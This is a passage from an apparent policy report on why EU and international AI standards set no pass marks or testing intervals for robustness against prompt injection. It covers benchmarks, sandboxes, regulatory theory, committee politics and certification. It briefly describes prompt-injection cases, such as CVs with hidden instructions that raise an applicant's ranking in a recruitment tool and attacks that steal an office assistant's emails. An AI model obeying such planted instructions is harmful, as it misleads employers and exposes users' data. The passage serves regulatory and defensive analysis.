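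Several features of MLCommons' approach would suit a standard. MLCommons keeps the exact attacks secret so developers can't train on them, but lets authorised auditors inspect the evidence. It also separates scoring a response from deciding what to allow. One document defines scores from 0 to 2 for how far a response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and how far it helps someone carry it out. A second document defines which scores count as a violation. A standards committee could adopt the scoring and let a regulator in each sector choose the limits.

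The benchmark's grades are less useful as pass marks because most of them are relative. If the reference system responds unsafely to 20 percent of the attacks, another system must respond unsafely to no more than 10 percent to earn "Very Good", whether or not that rate is acceptable. Only "Excellent" has an absolute limit, 0.1 percent. Applying that limit would require an extremely accurate automated judge, because a perfect system would miss the grade if the judge wrongly flagged 1 percent of its safe responses.

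MLCommons' judge is much less accurate than that. On human-labelled responses, it missed 16.4 percent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones. If it wrongly flagged safe responses that often throughout the benchmark, a perfectly safe system would appear unsafe 37.9 percent of the time, twice the average the benchmark reports under attack. The judge's error rates on the main test must therefore be different, and nobody has measured them. Maple and colleagues themselves warn against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise.

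The benchmark also covers only single written prompts. It leaves out AI agents, longer conversations and attackers who adjust to a model's replies. MLCommons plans a better judge, more human-labelled responses and wider attack coverage for version 1.1. It has also contributed to ISO/IEC 42119-8, part of an international series on testing AI, by advising on how to disclose results, so some of this work may reach a formal standard.

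Gray Swan's competition material is the closest thing to a shared test for agents. The company is releasing the scenarios, the judging system and a small sample of attacks, while the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI receive the full data. Both could maintain a secret, regularly renewed test, but neither has a mandate to set a pass mark for the EU.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company tests a system, sometimes under real conditions, with an authority's help before putting it on the market. By recording how a recruitment tool scored on an attack test and then how often it failed with real applicants, the authority could start to link scores to harm, which benchmarks alone don't do. Tamponi and colleagues want sandboxes for particular fields, since a general one can't meet every participant's needs.

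The AI Act makes national authorities responsible for sandboxes and originally required at least one in every member state by 2 August 2026. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), citing the European Parliament's research service, reports that only Spain had one running in August 2025 and that sixteen countries had announced no plans. Spain's had hosted 12 high-risk systems, too few to set reliable limits for even one field. The 2026 amendment later moved the deadline. CMS reports that the AI Office is also due to run an EU-level sandbox from 2028, after the duties for recruitment and credit scoring have begun.

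National sandboxes could also produce conflicting evidence. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that authorities will have unequal resources and that companies may choose the less stringent authorities. To combine results from several countries, the authorities would first have to agree on a common test and reporting format, which a standard could provide without setting a pass mark.

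## Institutional reasons why requirements stay general

The organisations that write standards have their own reasons to keep them general. A general standard suits more customers, meets less opposition in committee, and lets everyone involved avoid deciding how much risk is acceptable. Technical difficulty doesn't explain why so few texts set a test interval, or why no published standard sets a pass mark for prompt injection.

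### One standard for every industry

A bank, a hospital and a maker of road-sign software can all get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, because this management-system standard sets no level of performance for their products. The auditor examines how each organisation sets and applies its own criteria, and can do this the same way in any industry.

If ISO and IEC added a limit on successful attacks, no single number would suit every certified company. Certifiers would also need laboratories like the ones FIDO uses to test face recognition with fake faces, so each certificate would cost more.

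The form of the standard therefore explains quite well why it has no pass mark, but not why it has no testing interval. When to test and what to do after a failure are management decisions, so a management-system standard could require a test every 90 days without setting any limit on the result.

### The case for regulating management

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) contrasts three ways to regulate a company. A regulator can prescribe a technology ("install this filter on every incoming document") or set a level of performance ("no more than 2 percent of attacks may succeed"). It can also require the company to plan, which means looking for hazards, choosing its own measures against them and checking that they work. The paper calls this third approach management-based regulation.

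They argue that having each company do its own planning can work well when companies differ a lot and the regulator can't easily measure results. In that situation, no single technology suits all the companies, and a performance limit is of little use if nobody can tell who has met it. Each company also knows its own production process much better than the regulator does.

ISO/IEC 42001 has companies manage AI much as food companies manage safety under a method called HACCP. A food company works out where contamination could occur, sets a limit at each of those points (such as a minimum cooking temperature), monitors it and corrects any lapse.

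Coglianese and Crum apply the theory to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They consider fixed "guardrails" unrealistic for AI and prefer flexible "leashes", meaning management-based rules. The Society for Risk Analysis' press release for the paper, *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), gives AI's heterogeneity as the reason.

Coglianese and Lazer's theory is convincing for some risks. An authority can't measure how often a chatbot helps someone build a weapon, because the event is too rare, and the developer knows far more about the model. But prompt injection fits the theory's conditions much less well. An authority could send 300 CVs with hidden instructions to a recruitment tool and count how many moved up the ranking, without needing to understand the model. Where results are this easy to measure, the theory supports a performance limit.

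Management-based regulation also demands a lot from the regulator. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that regulators have to intervene at several stages of production and face ambiguity about what counts as "good management". Coglianese and Crum, who compare this kind of regulation to a leash, likewise stress that it protects people only under firm oversight. Under the AI Act, most providers of Annex III systems, such as recruitment tools, assess their own compliance, so oversight may be weak.

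### Evidence from pollution and food safety

Coglianese and Nash noted in *Management-Based Strategies* (2006) that there were relatively few empirical studies of the approach. One of the better studies, Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), examined American states that required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. Most of these states didn't require factories to carry out their plans. Even so, factories in states with the planning requirement cut their reported releases by roughly 30 percent more than comparable factories elsewhere, though the effect faded after about six years.

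This is decent evidence that a duty to plan can change what companies do, at least for a while, although the factories reported their own releases and the states that chose to regulate may have differed from the rest in other ways. Bennear could do the study only because federal law already required factories to report how many pounds of each chemical they released. AI providers don't have to publish attack success rates in any comparable form, so nobody could yet repeat her study for AI security.

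American meat inspection shows that a regulator can require both a planning process and a numerical limit. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt HACCP and also set limits for salmonella. A chicken plant could have at most 12 positive samples out of 51. This limit left a margin for chance, since a plant with a true contamination rate of 20 percent would pass about 80 percent of the time.

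The limits were hard to enforce. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department couldn't treat a beef-grinding plant as insanitary just because it had failed the salmonella test, since the bacteria might have arrived in the meat the plant bought. A company that builds its product on another company's language model could make a similar argument about prompt injection. A lawmaker who wants an enforceable limit would have to specify who is responsible for a weakness in a component bought from a supplier.

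### What a committee can agree on

The European Commission describes standardisation as private, market-driven and based on consensus. In standards work, consensus means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial point. Suppose different committee members want to limit the attack success rate to 0.1, 1 and 5 percent. Somebody will object to any number the chair proposes. Hardly anyone will object to "the provider shall define acceptance criteria", because each member can keep using the number they prefer.

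General wording doesn't guarantee agreement, though. The draft of EN 18286, the EU's quality management standard, let providers choose their own thresholds and still failed its public enquiry. Groups that work by consensus can also agree on numbers. The FIDO Alliance's members set limits on how often fake faces and fingerprints may get through. The members include companies that accept logins as well as device makers, and agreement was probably easier because some of them lose money when a fake gets through.

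Committees also lack data on how products perform. A tester needs about 2,300 attempts on each product to tell a 1 percent attack success rate from a 2 percent rate (for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level). Testing 20 products before setting a limit would therefore take about 46,000 attempts. Software could run them in a few days, but the committee has no laboratory, and its experts are mostly volunteers or paid by their employers.

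Slow standard-setting also gives drafters a reason to prefer wording that won't need revision. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, lists limited adaptation to fast-moving technologies, particularly software, among the weaknesses of the European system.

### Nobody has to choose the number

Setting a pass mark involves a technical question about how to test and a political one about how many failures people should have to accept. The EU's legislators left both to the standards bodies when they wrote "appropriate" into Article 15. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry into the process with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, in which she pointed out that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well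 as technical ones. A committee of engineers can reasonably feel it has no mandate to make the discretionary choices, and pass them on to the provider.

The European Commission can't itself supply a number that a standard leaves out. In its February 2026 reply to the inquiry, it wrote that it checks whether a standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law, but has no power to interfere in technical content if both conditions are met. Seven of its officials observe the work of JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI standards, but they have no vote and don't draft.

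The Commission has some influence over detail because it assesses standards against a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under this checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the drafts. One of the main problems they found was the "level of granularity of technical requirements". It is unclear from the reply whether the drafts had too little detail or too much, but given the checklist, too little is much more likely. If so, the Commission has been pushing the committee towards more specific texts.

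The Commission also decided that ISO/IEC 42001 wasn't suitable for the Act's quality management duty because of "foundational differences" in how the two texts treat risk. The European Commission's earlier *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explains that risk in the ISO standard means risk to the organisation, while in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could manage the first kind well and neglect the second. For example, a recruitment tool that wrongly rejects applicants poses little risk to its seller if the applicants never find out.

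The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, will be a good test of how strictly the Commission applies its checklist. Read strictly, a clause that lets each provider set its own pass mark leaves room for an arbitrary choice, though a looser reading would accept the clause if an assessor can verify that the provider set a pass mark and justified it. The checklist supports the strict reading, but the word "appropriate" in Article 15 gives the Commission little basis for requiring a particular number.

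### The complaint about industry influence

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, has a different explanation. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large technology companies dominate JTC 21 and that the Commission had failed to ensure an open and balanced process. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients.

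The two sides disagree even about who takes part:

| Source | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| Corporate Europe Observatory's count, by January 2025 | 143 participants: more than half from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia, 9% from civil society |
| Commission, January 2025 | More than 200 registered experts, with industry in the majority |
| Committee's own questionnaire, launched March 2025 | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half |

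The campaigners counted 143 experts, leaving out at least 57 who were registered. More than half of the 143, or at least 72, worked for a company or consultancy, but that would be only 36 percent of 200 if none of the others did. The questionnaire may understate corporate ties, because an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. The Commission gives no response rate for it and concedes that it holds no official statistics on who the experts represent. The Commission said earlier that industry was in the majority, which makes the campaigners' figure more plausible.

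Headcount doesn't measure influence, because a company that pays one engineer to work on a draft full-time can achieve more than five people who attend an occasional meeting. But the group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management has a convenor from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, and the European consumer association has experts in every working group. The EU funds all of these organisations' standards work, with amounts ranging from an average of €366,000 a year for the trade unions to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for them to contribute.

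The Commission defends industry's role in writing technical requirements on the grounds that companies have the necessary expertise and are the main users of the result. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because these would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider.

CEN and CENELEC answer that anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and that they have publicised the AI standards more than usual, including through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. In their response to the EU's Single Market Strategy, CEN and CENELEC (2025) also called for more participation by small firms, civil society and academia, and named lack of awareness as one of the biggest barriers.

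On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman closed the case without finding maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

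The decision concerns whether the Commission did its job properly. Neither the decision nor the participation figures can establish whether companies made the standards vaguer. To show that they did, someone would need to find a proposed pass mark or test interval in an early draft, see who objected to it, and compare the next version. CEN-CENELEC's rules keep working documents within participating organisations, and its code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about who said what.

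Companies may not always want vaguer texts. The Commission notes that they use harmonised standards to gain legal certainty, and a clear test provides more certainty than a duty to be "appropriate". Some campaigners might also oppose a numerical limit, since a 2 percent cap on wrongful rejections would officially tolerate those that fall within it. It is well documented that companies take part in standard-setting, but they could be pushing for either vagueness or clarity.

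### Who gains from flexibility

A company's interest in a fixed limit depends on how its product would score. Suppose the law limited the attack success rate of AI office assistants to 2 percent and one provider measured 3 percent. A customer whose emails were stolen in an attack could use that result in court. If the law required only "appropriate" robustness, the provider could hire an expert to argue that 3 percent was reasonable. A provider that measured 0.5 percent would prefer the fixed limit, because passing a recognised test would help it defend itself.

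Under the EU's code of practice, each provider sets its own limit, which puts the most careful companies at a competitive disadvantage. A common limit would remove that disadvantage, so these companies have a reason to support one. They also have a reason to ask for a limit that only they can meet.

Another reason is the cost of testing, which is higher per customer for small firms. If an outside test costs €50,000, it adds 50 cents per customer for a company with 100,000 customers and €50 for one with 1,000. Small firms may therefore oppose mandatory tests even if they would welcome clearer rules. A free test they could run themselves would weaken this objection, but the results would be less trustworthy than a laboratory's.

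The evidence is clearer for governments, because they have publicly made rules less specific. The EU dropped its binding monitoring template and the White House dropped its annual review, and neither change came from a standards committee. A government that sets a maximum acceptable success rate for attacks takes on some of the blame for attacks that succeed within that limit, so leaving the choice to companies is politically safer.

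### Common specifications

Nobody has to choose the number. The most direct remedy is common specifications, which the Commission can write itself. The Commission has a public mandate, and people could hold it responsible for the number it chose.

In February 2026 the Commission wrote that it wasn't planning any common specifications for the AI Act. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Waiting for the standards makes sense if they arrive soon, but if the cybersecurity standard turns out to be inadequate in 2027, the Commission would have very little time to write a replacement before the duties for recruitment and credit scoring begin that December.

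The Commission says it has the expertise to review standards. Designing a test is harder because it involves choosing attacks, running them on real products and defending the pass mark against companies that fail. The Commission could hire outside laboratories to do that work.

Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, raises two other difficulties. Copyright is unresolved, which matters if the Commission wants to reuse a test method that belongs to ISO or CEN. Extending common specifications to more laws before the EU has reformed its standards system could also create fragmentation and uncertainty.

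The Commission proposed that reform in October 2026. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the proposal sets clearer deadlines and clarifies when the Commission may fall back on common specifications. Interim documents could support conformity before the full standard is finished, so providers might be able to use a completed test for prompt injection without waiting for the rest of a cybersecurity standard. The Commission expects the average development time for a standard to fall from six years to four. Four years is still much too long for a list of attacks, though it would be short enough for a test interval or a rule on reporting results. The European Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal.

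### Opening up the committees

Publishing the experts' affiliations would help settle the argument about who takes part, but wouldn't by itself make a standard more specific. Publishing the comments on each draft, with the category of organisation that made them, would be more useful because readers could see whether drafters rejected a pass mark because companies objected or because nobody could agree on a test.

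The Commission argues that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN-CENELEC, which sells standards. Experts might also speak less freely. Publishing the comments after the final vote, without personal names, would address some of these concerns. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted that the EU's Court of Justice had not decided whether an overriding public interest could also cover minutes and lists of participants.

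The Court has been clearer about finished standards, ruling in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission accepts that this applies once it has cited a standard in the Official Journal, as it did with EN 18286 in October. Its proposed reform would put such standards in free repositories. Free access makes it easier to spot vague clauses, but only after the committee has finished the standard.

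### Contracts and private certification

A buyer can set a pass mark without a committee's agreement. A city that wants an office assistant could write the invented clause, with its limit of 10 in 500, into the contract and require an outside tester. The contract would then bind that provider to all six parts of an operational requirement.

Few buyers have the expertise to write a contract clause that specifies a test, and a small customer can't force a large vendor to accept one. If ten cities each wrote their own test, the vendor would have to pass all ten. Public bodies could avoid this by agreeing on a shared clause, which would also give drafters results from real products for choosing a limit.

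Private certification offers buyers a ready-made test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, launched a certification standard called AIUC-1 in 2025. Its published requirements include adversarial testing by outside experts at least every three months, covering attacks such as prompt injection. AIUC-1 specifies a testing interval, which most public texts leave open, even though private and public standard-setters face the same fast-changing attacks and immature metrics.

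The certification doesn't appear to set a common maximum attack success rate. Two certified agents could therefore differ widely in how well they resist attack, so a buyer should ask for the test results as well as the certificate.

The company earns more if more businesses want certified and insured agents, which could tempt it to make the AIUC-1 certificate easy to get. Insurance creates some pressure in the other direction, because whoever underwrites the policies loses money when a certified agent causes a covered loss. The strength of that pressure depends on what the policy covers. If it excludes losses from prompt injection, the insurer pays nothing when the test misses a weakness to such attacks.

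Such schemes could eventually gain legal weight. The Commission's proposed reform would allow greater use of technical specifications from outside the official standards bodies, subject to conditions and safeguards. A private test that supported an EU law would need the same scrutiny as a harmonised standard, including public access to its pass marks and the evidence behind them.
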